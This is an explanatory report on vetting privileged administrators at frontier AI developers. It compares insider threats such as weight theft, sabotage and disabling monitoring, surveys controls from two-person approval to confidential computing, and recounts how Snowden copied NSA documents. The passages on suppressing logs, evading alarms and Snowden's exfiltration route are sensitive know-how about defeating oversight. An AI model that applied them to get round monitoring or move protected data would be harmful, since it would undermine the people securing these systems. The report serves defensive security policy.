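# Vetting privileged infrastructure and security administrators at frontier AI developers

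## Who the administrators are and what government vetting involves

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each employs administrators who keep its computers running and keep intruders out, and who can usually reach parts of the system that their colleagues cannot. The US government has long vetted the people who work with its secrets by investigating their lives and deciding whether to trust them with access. Investigators can look into only so many people. If the government can vet only some of a developer's staff, should the administrators come first?

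The government already grades its own positions by the damage their holders could do. After a presidential memorandum (NSPM-11) offered willing AI companies help with vetting, Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) recommended grading positions at AI developers the same way. Most staff would get a light check, and the heaviest scrutiny would fall on "the few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards". The article doesn't specify which jobs this covers, but it would include some administrators and might include some researchers.

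### The jobs and the access that comes with them

A developer trains a model on a training cluster, a large set of linked machines working on one task. The numbers set by this training are called the model's weights. They matter so much to security because anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's permission.

Most staff log in to such machines as ordinary users with limited permissions. Privileged access is the right to configure, maintain or override the system. Its highest level is root access, which lets a person override the permissions set for everyone else on the machine. The *privileged user* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives "root user" and "superuser" as synonyms and describes such a person as "authorized (and therefore, trusted)" to perform security functions that ordinary users may not. Authorisation alone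 does not show that a person deserves this trust, which is what vetting is supposed to find out.

"Administrator" is a convenient word for anyone whose job brings privileged access, and it covers three kinds of work.

System administrators look after the accounts, devices and networks that the whole company uses. Anthropic's advertisement for an *IT Systems Engineer* describes a job of this type, with duties that include managing laptops, cloud systems and "identity and access management" (controlling who can log in to what). A typical task is changing an account's permissions when its owner joins, moves team or leaves, which requires power over other people's access.

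A site-reliability engineer keeps large computer systems running, mostly by writing software to do it. Google's *Introduction* to the field describes hiring software engineers to run the company's products and to automate work that system administrators would otherwise do, often by hand. At an AI developer, these systems include the training clusters. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Frontier Clusters Infrastructure* advertisement is for someone to bring new machines into service from bare metal, before they have an operating system, and to upgrade their firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. The engineer also diagnoses urgent faults and tries to cut the time a cluster takes to restart from hours to minutes. Anyone installing an operating system on a machine almost certainly has complete control of it at that moment.

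Anthropic has a comparable team, whose *Staff Infrastructure Engineer, Cluster Infrastructure* post covers clusters from set-up to retirement, in the company's own data centres and those of the major cloud providers. The team also builds AI agents that automate some of this work, so software directed by the engineers carries out part of the privileged activity. Background checks on the engineers would cover that software only indirectly.

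Security engineers build and run the defences. OpenAI divides this work between at least two teams. The engineer in its *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* listing helps protect the storage and access routes for model weights. Projects include encrypting checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, and managing the passwords and keys that systems use to reach one another. The engineer in the *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* listing writes and tunes the rules that flag colleagues who may be abusing their access or stealing intellectual property. This engineer needs records of what other staff do on the company's systems and some power over which actions set off an alarm.

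These advertisements list duties, so the reader has to infer permissions from them. Someone who installs operating systems probably has root access. Someone who designs an encryption scheme is less likely to have it, because a careful employer can let that person write the code and have others deploy it. Employers can also require two authorised people for any sensitive action, which is known as two-person control. Two engineers with the same job title at different companies may therefore have quite different permissions.

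All of these administrators are insiders, meaning people with authorised access who could misuse it, knowingly or not. An engineer who sells the model weights is an insider threat, and so is an honest engineer whose stolen password lets in a foreign intelligence service. Vetting is much more useful against the first kind of threat than the second.

### Four kinds of vetting

People use "background check" loosely for several inquiries that differ a good deal in depth and in who makes the decision.

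The shallowest form of vetting is the employer's own check. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say the standard commercial check covers criminal records and past employment and usually nothing else. They argue that it cannot detect contacts with foreign intelligence services or debts that would expose someone to blackmail. All three of OpenAI's advertisements carry the same notice that the company will run background checks within the law and will consider qualified applicants who have arrest or conviction records. Such boilerplate is poor evidence of how a company vets people for its most sensitive posts, but it shows the ordinary starting point.

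A public-trust determination is a government decision about posts that involve no access to classified information but in which misconduct could damage the government's work or the public's confidence in it. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, explains that the hiring agency makes this decision as part of its wider judgement of whether a person's character and conduct make them suitable for government work.

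A security clearance is a decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information. Its three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, reflect how much harm disclosure could do. According to *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), an applicant must be a US citizen, have a government sponsor and be filling a position that requires classified access. Clearance holders can see particular information only if they also need it for their job. Some administrators at AI developers may be unable to hold a clearance because they are not US citizens. Anthropic's advertisement for an IT systems engineer, for example, offers visa sponsorship.

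A facility clearance allows a company to take on classified work and, where the contract calls for it, keep classified material on its premises. The company's engineers each still need a personal clearance before they can see anything classified. Gekker and colleagues want the government to help AI companies obtain facility clearances, partly because companies without them cannot do classified work or receive classified warnings about threats they face.

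None of the three government decisions fits an administrator at a private AI developer very well. Model weights are generally company property, not classified information, so a person can hold root access to a training cluster without needing a clearance. The nearest fit is another government category, the "sensitive position". The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), or SEAD 4, apply this term to any post whose holder could materially harm national security, with or without access to classified information. People in such posts face the same standards as people with clearances. The category covers only positions within or in support of a federal agency, so a cluster engineer whose job seems to match the rest of the definition may still fall outside it.

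### How a clearance works

The clearance process starts when a government agency, or a contractor already cleared for classified work, sponsors a person, usually after making a conditional job offer. Individuals cannot apply for themselves, so an administrator could not seek a clearance simply to reassure an employer.

The applicant then fills in a long disclosure form, which for most clearances is still Standard Form 86 (SF-86). The government has only begun to replace it with a new Personnel Vetting Questionnaire. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the government's vetting reforms, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that just over 300 of the new forms were collected between April and June 2026. The inquiry goes well beyond an employer's check and covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, some mental-health treatment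 and social media activity. It also depends heavily on candour. Deliberate falsehoods and omissions count against the applicant in their own right, and some false statements carry legal penalties.

Some agencies grant an interim clearance after initial database checks, so a person may start work before the full investigation ends. Investigators then check the form against records and, where the level of clearance requires it, interview the applicant, references and other contacts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out more than 95 percent of federal background investigations. Its investigators gather information and pass it on but do not decide the case.

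That falls to an adjudicator, a trained official at the sponsoring agency who weighs the file against SEAD 4. The directive's 13 guidelines include allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, financial problems, criminal conduct, drug misuse and the handling of protected information. The last guideline, on the use of information technology, probably comes closest to an administrator's daily work, while most of the others concern loyalties, debts, habits and honesty. Adjudicators must consider the "whole person", which means weighing favourable facts against unfavourable ones and asking how serious and how recent any misconduct was. A past mistake rarely disqualifies anyone automatically, but one sufficiently serious problem can be enough for a refusal, and the adjudicator must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

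Once approved, people are vetted continuously. The government used to reinvestigate them every five to ten years, so someone could run up debts or acquire a criminal record in between without being noticed. Automated systems now check people against records of criminal activity, terrorism, suspicious financial activity, credit and foreign travel, along with public records and any agency-specific information. Under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), staff at cleared contractors no longer face periodic reinvestigations but must submit an updated questionnaire every five years. Walsh and colleagues describe all federal employees, contractors and service members as already enrolled in continuous vetting. The Performance Accountability Council gives a lower figure of 78 percent for the quarter to June 2026, which is safer to use because it is the reform's own progress count.

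Continuous vetting mainly covers a person's life outside the job. It could reveal that a cluster engineer had been arrested or had fallen deep into debt, but it would not normally reveal that the engineer had copied a checkpoint. Detecting that requires user activity monitoring, which means recording and reviewing what people do on a computer system. At a private developer, the employer is responsible for this monitoring.

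Developers could also build a private version of the government's vetting system. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose one in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of rules for Security Level 5. This is the highest of five levels that RAND has defined for AI developers, and it is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The proposal would sort staff into five grades by their access to the most important models and to critical infrastructure. Staff in the lowest grade would undergo basic checks, and the top two grades would add interviews with the person and with references. Only people in the top grade could enter the most protected areas unescorted, and even they would work under a two-person rule. Thiergart and colleagues think this is about the most a private company can do, but they leave open whether it is enough or whether vetting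 at this level needs powers that only the government has.

### Theft, sabotage and disabling the controls

The case for vetting administrators first depends partly on which actions by a malicious insider worry the government most.

The most familiar harm is theft, in which an insider copies the weights, or the research and code that would help a rival build a similar model, and takes them out of the company. Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira, both technicians with security clearances, did this kind of harm when they took US government secrets. Because the developer still has the originals, it may not notice the theft.

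Sabotage damages the developer's own systems. An insider might wreck a training run, or tamper with a model so that it behaves badly in circumstances the insider chooses. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, separates malicious modification of an AI system from sabotage. The distinction is useful for some engineering purposes but matters less for vetting, because both involve someone using legitimate access to corrupt or break those systems.

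The third harm is disabling the controls that monitor other people. A security engineer might loosen a detection rule, or a system administrator might switch off a log or quietly give an account more rights than it should have. Nothing has been stolen and no model has been damaged at that point, but another insider or an outside intruder can now steal or sabotage with less chance of discovery. Investigators may later find that the records they need do not exist.

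A defence against one of these harms can be useless against another. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on how much data can leave the protected systems holding the weights, so that a thief would struggle to get a large model out even if every other safeguard failed. That limit would not stop someone from corrupting the model inside those systems.

The jobs that give someone the opportunity also differ from one harm to another. Researchers as well as administrators may be able to steal a model's weights, since Thiergart and colleagues list training, fine-tuning and research into a model's inner workings among the activities whose systems need direct access to the weights, and researchers do much of that work. Researchers can also sabotage a model through the training code and data they handle every day. Turning off the monitoring, however, normally takes privileged access to the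 monitoring system itself. Administrators therefore seem the natural group to start with if that is the most feared harm, but if theft of the weights is, there is as much reason to investigate some researchers.

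## What privileged access allows: the analysis behind the claim of highest risk

The case for calling administrators a developer's riskiest insiders rests mostly on what a dishonest administrator could do with their access, not on how likely any administrator is to become dishonest. This reasoning is useful when there are few cases to count, but it can only show that administrators have the opportunity to do harm.

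The case for treating administrators as the highest risk is that they can reach material they do not need, give themselves or others access, and alter the records that would expose them. Security staff also know what the company monitors. An administrator's ordinary work includes the odd things a thief might do, such as logging in to unfamiliar machines at three in the morning.

### The argument from access

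Unlike a researcher who fine-tunes a model, an engineer who upgrades the operating system underneath it does not need to use its weights, but root access generally lets the engineer open the files anyway. Employers can reduce this unneeded access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of recommendations from an industry body, advises "least privilege", which means giving people and software only the access their work requires. This is harder to do for administrators than for most staff, because the permissions needed to repair a system often let someone do almost anything to it.

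Administrators who manage the company's accounts can often also give extra rights to a spare account or a friend. An employer who counts only the people currently allowed to read the weights may therefore miss several who could give themselves permission. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which introduced the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, defines a "sensitive interaction" broadly for this sort of reason. The term covers direct access to the weights, code that can reach them, and any code or configuration file that affects the system's security. On that definition, an engineer who has never opened a file of weights may handle sensitive assets every day.

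Most companies would hope to catch such abuse in their logs, the automatic records of who did what. But an administrator with root access to the machine that produces a record may be able to suppress it, and one with root access to the machine that collects the records may be able to delete it later. At SL2, RAND recommends storage that accepts new entries but no edits. By SL4, the hardware itself has to prevent editing, for example by sending entries over a one-way link to a separate network. The hardware requirement would be hard to justify if software could reliably restrain everyone with high privileges.

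Security staff also know where the alarms are and which systems are not yet covered. One of RAND's measures for SL3 is the honeypot, a decoy such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alert when someone opens it. Most employees are not supposed to know where the honeypots are, and at SL4 there should be monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. This secrecy does not protect against the staff who build and run the honeypots and monitoring systems, because they already know about them.

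The claim about odd behaviour is plausible but harder to test. Clusters fail at night and at weekends, and the engineer on call may have to move large files or restart services on machines that somebody else normally looks after. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from RAND, recommends software that learns the normal behaviour of each account and flags departures from it, including unusual administrative actions. Departures are fairly easy to define for a researcher who uses the same few code repositories every week, but much harder to define for an engineer on call, and a rule strict enough to catch a thief may also alert the security team whenever a disk fails. At higher security levels, the paper also recommends compulsory holidays and rotation of duties, so that someone else does the job for a while and may notice what the regular holder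 has been doing.

Some of these claims are stronger than others. Excess reach and the power to grant access follow almost directly from what administrators do. Whether they can alter logs depends on how the employer built the logging system, and it is mainly the security team that knows how the alarms work. How hard it is to distinguish unusual behaviour from routine work depends on the quality of the monitoring, which outsiders can rarely judge.

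### Where the weights are and who controls the way in

Administrators' access matters more because a developer's weights exist in many places at once. RAND considers five settings: training, research, internal use by the developer, public services, and "on-premises" deployment, in which another organisation runs the model on its own machines.

The weights are stored as very large files, often in several versions because training produces checkpoints. Infrastructure engineers usually run the storage. RAND's basic rules are to keep the weights on servers and off laptops, encrypt them, and hold the keys in a separate system. RAND warns that a company may also have copies it has lost track of, for instance because a researcher moved a model to another server to work on it.

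On ordinary hardware, a model's weights must be decrypted before it can run. The machines that train it or answer users' questions therefore hold readable weights in memory, where someone with root access can generally reach them. Site-reliability and cluster engineers usually have that access, while researchers who run jobs on the same machines often do not.

Backup copies of a model are easier to overlook than the originals. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to keep backups in case someone corrupts or deletes a model, and to encrypt them like the originals. Storage administrators normally look after these copies, and few researchers have a reason to open one. Backups are probably where administrators' access most clearly exceeds that of researchers.

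Serving a model to the public creates still more copies of its weights. A developer with many customers may run its model in several data centres, some owned by cloud companies with their own administrators and technicians. If the government vetted only the developer's staff, it would miss these people. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet its SL4 requirements for isolating the weights, though a more specialised service might.

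Access to all these copies depends on a few central systems:

- The identity system records who each person is and what they may log in to. System administrators usually run it.
- The key-management system holds the encryption keys, without which a copied file is useless. Security engineers usually control it.
- The deployment system installs new software. Infrastructure engineers usually run it, and it matters because a program running alongside the weights may be able to read them.
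- The logging system is often a joint responsibility. Infrastructure engineers keep it running, while security engineers choose what to record and examine the results.

A person who controls only one of these systems may not get far. If one engineer controls the storage and another holds the keys, neither can obtain readable files alone. The Frontier Model Forum recommends dividing duties this way so that no single person or team can carry out an operation that affects the whole system. The danger an administrator poses therefore depends heavily on how many of these systems they control. At a well-organised developer, perhaps only a handful of people could reach readable weights and cover their tracks alone. Where one small team built everything in a hurry, most of the team might be able to.

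### What RAND found about insiders

As applied to AI, this argument draws most heavily on *Securing AI Model Weights*. The paper is based on a literature review and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It lists 38 ways an attacker might get at a model's weights, grouped into nine categories. One category, human intelligence, includes bribing, persuading or extorting an employee, and training an agent who then applies for a sensitive job.

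RAND also explains why recruitment may be easier than outsiders assume. A foreign intelligence service does not have to reveal itself. It can pose as a campaign for openness to someone who thinks the company is too secretive, or as a group trying to slow AI down to someone who fears the technology. An employee who would never knowingly help a foreign state might help such a group. These tactics are not specific to administrators, but a recruiter who can choose the target will presumably look for someone with wide access.

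The experts disagreed about much but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. RAND's SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, and RAND calls insider threats "one of the biggest risks" for a system at that level. Protection against them starts at SL3, where the recommendations include background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or to "any sensitive systems". The screening would therefore cover many administrators who do not work on models.

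This does not establish that administrators are the riskiest insiders. RAND recommends the same screening for people who work with weights and people who run sensitive systems, and does not rank the two groups. Its evidence is expert judgement, and only two of the 32 interviewees were specialists in insider threats. The analysis also covers only the theft of weights, so it gives little direct support to the argument that administrators are especially dangerous as saboteurs.

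Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 analysis, has since written that people who could "unilaterally undermine" the security of important systems may one day need special protection from threats. This group would include some administrators. For screening, however, Nevo uses the broader category of AI personnel with access to sensitive systems.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which Nevo co-wrote, shifts the emphasis towards researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name security personnel and people whose research is rich in valuable techniques as examples of staff whose jobs call for background screening. They do not suggest screening either group first.

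### Administrators compared with other insiders

The comparison below assumes a developer with ordinary security and no special restrictions on root access. It is a judgement based on the duties of each job, and companies will differ.

| Role | Reach | Ability to act alone | Ability to hide it | Understanding of what they take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Wide: stored, running and backup copies, and the systems that govern access | High, unless an action needs a second person | High, especially for those who run logs or monitoring | Good on the systems, often limited on the research |
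| Researchers | Code, data and models for their own projects, sometimes including full weights | High for material they already use, low for the rest | Moderate: they rarely control the logs, but knowledge in their heads leaves no record | High |
| Executives | Wide knowledge of plans and results, usually with little direct access to machines | Low for weights, high for what they know | Moderate: staff may hesitate to question a request | Good on strategy, variable on technical detail |
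| Data-centre technicians | Physical access to machines and disks, with few rights to log in | Moderate, depending on guards and escorts | Moderate: software may miss physical acts, but cameras and entry records may not | Usually limited |

Administrators have wider access and can better conceal what they do. Their limited grasp of the research matters less than it seems, at least for theft of the weights, because the person who copies a model does not have to understand it and a foreign intelligence service can supply its own experts.

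However, the gap in access between administrators and researchers is smaller if many researchers can already read the weights. RAND noted in 2024 that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, gave its users full access to the weights. A researcher with such tools can copy a model without root access. At SL3, RAND would let up to 100 people run code of their choice on the weights through an interface that restricts its output. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies.

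Some of the experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought so deep a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. If a developer removes researchers' access but leaves root access unchanged, administrators become a larger share of the people who could steal the model. The case for vetting them first is then stronger than at a company where hundreds of researchers can read the weights.

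Some of a developer's most valuable secrets are techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, rather than the model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these "algorithmic insights". Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Many such insights are small. The attention mechanism central to today's language models, for instance, is compact enough that someone could disclose it in a phone call or at a party. The 20 experts in the study considered intelligence gathering through people the most serious kind of threat, and they worried about careless talk as well as deliberate betrayal.

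An administrator's advantages matter much less when the target is a technique. A researcher who remembers a technique does not need to copy a file, so there is no log to alter. The researcher can also explain why the technique works, what the team tried before it and which details matter. Stolen weights are useful immediately, but a stolen technique may improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A state with a serious AI programme might therefore get more from one well-placed researcher than from someone with root access.

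Administrators can still learn algorithmic secrets. With root access, they can open the design documents and code in which researchers write down their ideas, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that IT and infrastructure staff may need to know a technique to implement it. But if algorithmic secrets are the main concern, administrators are one of several groups with access to them, including executives, who hear about the most important results.

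### How technical limits reduce the power of root

Root access is powerful because of how most computers work, and engineers can change some of that. Doing so may let someone maintain a machine without being able to read or remove the model on it. Four measures matter most for achieving this.

The simplest safeguard is to make privileged access temporary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that administrators request elevated rights for a particular task, that the request be recorded, and that the system withdraw the rights automatically after a set time. Otherwise, the administrator has an ordinary account. This shortens the period in which a thief or an intruder could misuse the rights, and it gives investigators a stated reason to compare with what the person did. It does little against an administrator who waits for a real fault and abuses the access granted to fix it.

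Two-person control deals more directly with the lone insider. At SL3, RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code, and that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights. But someone still has to administer the approval system, and RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass it through a shortcut or another route to the files. One solution is to divide an encryption key mathematically among several people so that no one can unlock anything alone, even with root access to the approval system.

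Thiergart and colleagues also want two-person control for critical operations on the most important models, partly to make up for the limits of private vetting. They reproduce NIST's advice to rotate the pairs, which makes collusion harder, and to consider what happens when an emergency demands an immediate response. AI developers face this problem too, because a stalled training run wastes a lot of expensive computing time, and managers will be tempted to let one trusted engineer fix it without waiting for a colleague.

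Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of a frontier model because the model is so large. RAND gives the example of a researcher who may take out one gigabyte of results a month. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to remove a one-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model, and 50 people working together would need 20 months. RAND cautions that a thief may not need the full file, since a compressed copy can still perform well and part of a model may be enough. It therefore advises developers to assume the model is at most a tenth of its actual size. At a tenth of the size, one person would need about eight years and 50 people would need two months.

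Such a limit restrains administrators only if they cannot raise it. At SL4, RAND therefore moves the limit from software into hardware, such as cables with limited capacity, and applies it to every connection out of the protected area. Some of the experts thought the idea extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others expected it to be ineffective and to obstruct legitimate research. Even a strict limit would not stop an administrator from sending out a short document describing a new training technique.

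The most ambitious measure is confidential computing, which uses hardware encryption so that controlling a machine does not give access to the data on it. Part of the chip forms a sealed area that creates and keeps its own encryption key. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only inside that area, which runs only programs that the developer has checked and digitally signed. An administrator with root access to the rest of the machine can still switch it off or delete files, but cannot read the weights. RAND adds that the approved programs must have no way to output the weights or the key.

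If this works, people with root access to a cluster no longer hold the most dangerous position. More depends on the people who write, review and sign the approved programs, since an approved program might let the weights out. These people may be software or security engineers who never maintain a machine. A list of sensitive jobs based on root access would then be out of date, and two-person control would matter most when someone signs the code.

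The hardware is not yet good enough. In mid-2024, the experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but RAND judged it not yet ready for production use on AI chips. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial AI chips still fell short of SL5's requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a protected area in a separate processor to isolate their memory and check their code, whereas Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to do this itself. Manufacturers also do not design the technology to resist physical attacks, so it offers less protection against a dishonest data-centre technician than against a dishonest administrator working remotely. New security features take years to design into a chip, and the task force behind the draft hopes to give developers the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

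Developers could adopt temporary access, two-person approval and careful logging today, without new hardware. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that two or more administrators cooperate on security-critical tasks, but says its advice may not suit every company or situation. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the security of AI companies, estimates that frontier developers are at roughly SL3. If they fully met that level, a lone administrator would find it difficult to copy a model. But this rough overall estimate does not show that any particular company has RAND's limits on copying or applies two-person control to its own administrators, and developers' public accounts, which a later section examines, leave most of this unclear. The commentary also mentions a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the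 company had given a contractor.

Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Until better chips arrive, an administrator with root access to a machine running a frontier model can probably read its weights. The administrator's ability to get the weights out of the building unnoticed depends on controls that vary between developers.

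## Snowden and Teixeira: two cleared technicians who took secrets

The two best-known technicians to take secrets from systems they helped run both worked for the US government. Edward Snowden was a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In 2012 and 2013 he copied a vast number of classified documents and passed some to journalists. Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chatroom in 2022 and 2023.

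Both men held Top Secret clearances, so their cases weaken the argument that vetting administrators would prevent this kind of theft. They are also less typical of administrators than they seem, because much of what they did required no special computer privileges.

### Snowden's jobs and clearances

The fullest official account of Snowden is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The committee's staff worked on it for two years but did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, to avoid interfering with a possible prosecution. They spoke instead to officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. The dates, jobs and technical methods come largely from NSA and CIA records and are probably sound. The committee was openly hostile to Snowden, though, and its remarks about his character deserve more caution. For example, it states flatly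 in its summary that he never obtained the equivalent of a high-school diploma, but mentions in a footnote an associate who claims to have seen official records showing that he did.

Snowden spent most of his career in computer support. In 2005 a research centre at the University of Maryland sponsored him for a Top Secret clearance and employed him as a "security specialist" at its reception desk. A few months later he became a systems administrator on a CIA contract, and in August 2006 the CIA hired him directly for an entry-level job installing and maintaining communications equipment. He left in 2009 for Perot Systems, an NSA contractor that Dell bought the same year. After several other postings, Dell sent him to Hawaii at the end of March 2012 as a systems administrator at an NSA centre.

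His work there included moving large numbers of files between internal servers for other staff to use. This gave him a legitimate reason to handle material he had no need to read. It also made big transfers from his account look normal.

Snowden's first background investigation, in 2005, turned up one unfavourable item, from a woman who knew him and advised against giving him access to classified information. A counsellor he had seen recommended him without reservation, and he passed a polygraph, so he received his clearance.

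His record at the CIA was worse. Supervisors at his overseas post counselled him about his behaviour six times between October 2007 and April 2008. He tampered with the agency's performance-review software while completing his own review, and the CIA recalled him for a talk with the head of its technical officers in Europe. In September 2008 he asked to end the posting early. His managers refused. He flew back to Washington anyway for medical appointments, and the managers recommended that he not return.

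Very little of this reached the NSA. On 31 March 2009 its security staff looked Snowden up in Scattered Castles, the intelligence agencies' shared database of clearances, and found nothing against him. They approved his access a week later. An entry, redacted in the published review, was then added to his record. The NSA had already made its check, and the database did not alert it to the change. The House Intelligence Committee could not establish whether the NSA would have treated him differently if it had known. When Dell tried to move him to a job supporting CIA computer systems in September 2010, the CIA refused him access to its information because of that entry. Dell put him on leave for three months and then found him a post that needed no clearance.

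The government had another chance in 2011, when the contractor U.S. Information Services completed Snowden's periodic reinvestigation and reported nothing unfavourable. After the leaks, the National Counterintelligence Executive, then the government's senior counterintelligence office, reviewed the reinvestigation and found it incomplete. The investigators had not confirmed his CIA employment or spoken to his supervisors there. They had accepted his account of a past security violation without checking it. Their only character references were his mother and his girlfriend, both of whom he had listed himself.

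These were elementary failures. An investigator who spoke to Snowden's old supervisors would have heard that he ignored orders and quarrelled with managers. That would have been useful to know, but it would not have shown that he would take documents, which as far as the evidence shows he did not start doing until the following year. A polygraph before he moved to Hawaii did not help much either, since the first attempt was inconclusive and he passed the second.

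Colleagues noticed other things about Snowden, most of them ambiguous. One remembered him complaining about how little he had been able to see at the CIA, and another recalled him seeking information about the war in Iraq that had nothing to do with his job. A third had heard him say the government had gone too far with surveillance. In Hawaii he was chronically late for work and had few friends.

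In June 2012 Snowden installed a software patch that crashed servers and cut several NSA sites off from the network. When a manager sent a sarcastic group email asking who was responsible, Snowden replied to everyone, copied in a senior executive and accused the manager of "finger-pointing". He received a sharp reprimand and apologised. The House Intelligence Committee emphasises this episode because he began downloading documents in bulk on 12 July, about three weeks later. The timing suggests a grievance, but many administrators have similar disputes and very few of them go on to steal state secrets.

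A more telling sign came later in 2012, when a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal network drive held far more data than most people's and asked what he was doing. Snowden's explanation fitted his duties, but someone with an ordinary desk job would have found the same drive much harder to explain.

### How Snowden copied the documents

None of Snowden's methods required advanced computer skills. According to the House Intelligence Committee, he began with wget and DownThemAll, two programs that download files in bulk. Both were on the NSA's classified networks for administrators' routine work. He gave them lists of web addresses and wrote short scripts to collect every page in a numbered sequence. At this stage he did not try to pick out documents about surveillance or privacy.

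He then used his administrator rights to search other employees' personal drives and copy what interested him. These included the drives of people deciding whether to hire him for another job, where he looked for files about hiring and promotion. He also copied an entrance test, with the answers, for the NSA office that breaks into foreign computer networks. He passed the test, and the office offered him a post, which he turned down over the pay.

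Snowden still could not open some material that his co-workers could. The House Intelligence Committee found that he asked several of them for their login details so that he could reach it, without telling them why. One of them later lost a security clearance and resigned. Snowden disputes this part of the account.

Snowden also had to get the files off the network. He knew that software recorded what people did on ordinary desktop computers while connected to it. In late August 2012 he requested a different set-up, in which his desktop computer served only to connect to a virtual machine hosted elsewhere. NSA Hawaii was moving from full desktop computers to simple terminals at the time, and it used this hybrid as a cheap interim step. Many staff had one, so he needed no special approval. The set-up had a loophole that let him move documents onto removable storage, and the House Intelligence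 Committee found no evidence that the NSA knew about it. His earlier copying between servers had set off no alarms because moving large amounts of data was his job.

In late March 2013, Snowden joined the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton as an analyst at the NSA centre that helped to defend US military networks. The job gave him access to more documents than before, many of which he later removed. His new desk did not have a hybrid computer, so he drove twenty minutes back to his old office after hours to use one, although his new job gave him no reason to visit the building.

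The Department of Defense Inspector General estimates that Snowden took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013, from the NSA's internal network and a Top Secret network that the intelligence agencies share. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than 0.1% of these documents, and the House Intelligence Committee thought that Snowden probably did not know everything he had. The committee also found that most of the material concerned defence and intelligence matters unrelated to individuals' privacy.

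Nobody caught Snowden. He contacted the journalist Glenn Greenwald under a false name in December 2012 and the film-maker Laura Poitras the following month. On 15 May 2013 he told his supervisor that he needed two weeks of unpaid medical leave, and four days later he flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen started looking for him on 3 June, after his leave had run out, and reported him to NSA security on 5 June. Greenwald published the first story the same day. Snowden then named himself as the source. He flew on to Moscow, where Russia granted him asylum in August, and he has never stood trial.

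### What Snowden and his defenders dispute

Snowden and other critics reject the conclusions of the committee's report, according to The Intercept's *Newly declassified House intel report on Snowden is rifled with obvious falsehoods* (2016). His lawyer, Ben Wizner, called it "a dishonest report", as quoted in International Business Times UK's *Congressional report finds Edward Snowden did 'tremendous damage' to US*. Wizner said that after years of work the committee could not point to credible evidence of harm, and that Snowden's disclosures had led to historic reforms.

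The main dispute about Snowden is whether he was a whistleblower. He told the European Parliament in 2014 that he had raised concerns about NSA programmes with more than ten officials. The House Intelligence Committee asked the NSA for records and found nothing to support this. He did approach an NSA compliance office in June 2012, upset that he had failed a course on handling intercepted communications. In April 2013 he asked the agency's lawyers whether a training course was wrong to teach that executive orders have the same force as statutes. He did not object to the surveillance itself on either occasion.

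Snowden has also said that his breaking point was the March 2013 testimony to Congress by James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence. But his bulk downloading began eight months earlier, which does not fit that account. He might have had other reasons by then, and his co-workers' memories of his views on surveillance partly support that.

The House Intelligence Committee's legal position is weaker than it sounds. Snowden argues that as a contractor he had no protection if he complained. The committee answers that a 1998 law let contractors take complaints to Congress and that Defense Department rules would have helped to shield him from retaliation. But it concedes that the law did not explicitly prohibit reprisals, so a contractor who read it could reasonably have feared them. The committee's statement that he "was not a whistleblower" also relies on the legal meaning of the word,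 which excludes anyone who gives classified information to the public. His defenders use the word in the everyday sense of someone who exposes wrongdoing, and the committee's legal finding does not settle whether he was a whistleblower in that sense.

Snowden denies that he stole passwords or tricked colleagues into helping him. The committee bases its version on an NSA briefing to its staff and an NSA memorandum about the co-worker who resigned. That is reasonable evidence that something happened with at least one person's login, but it comes from the organisation Snowden had embarrassed. The dispute matters little for vetting, because even if he never used a colleague's login, his administrator rights let him search other people's drives, and his own accounts let him reach a great deal more.

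### Teixeira's job, clearance and warnings

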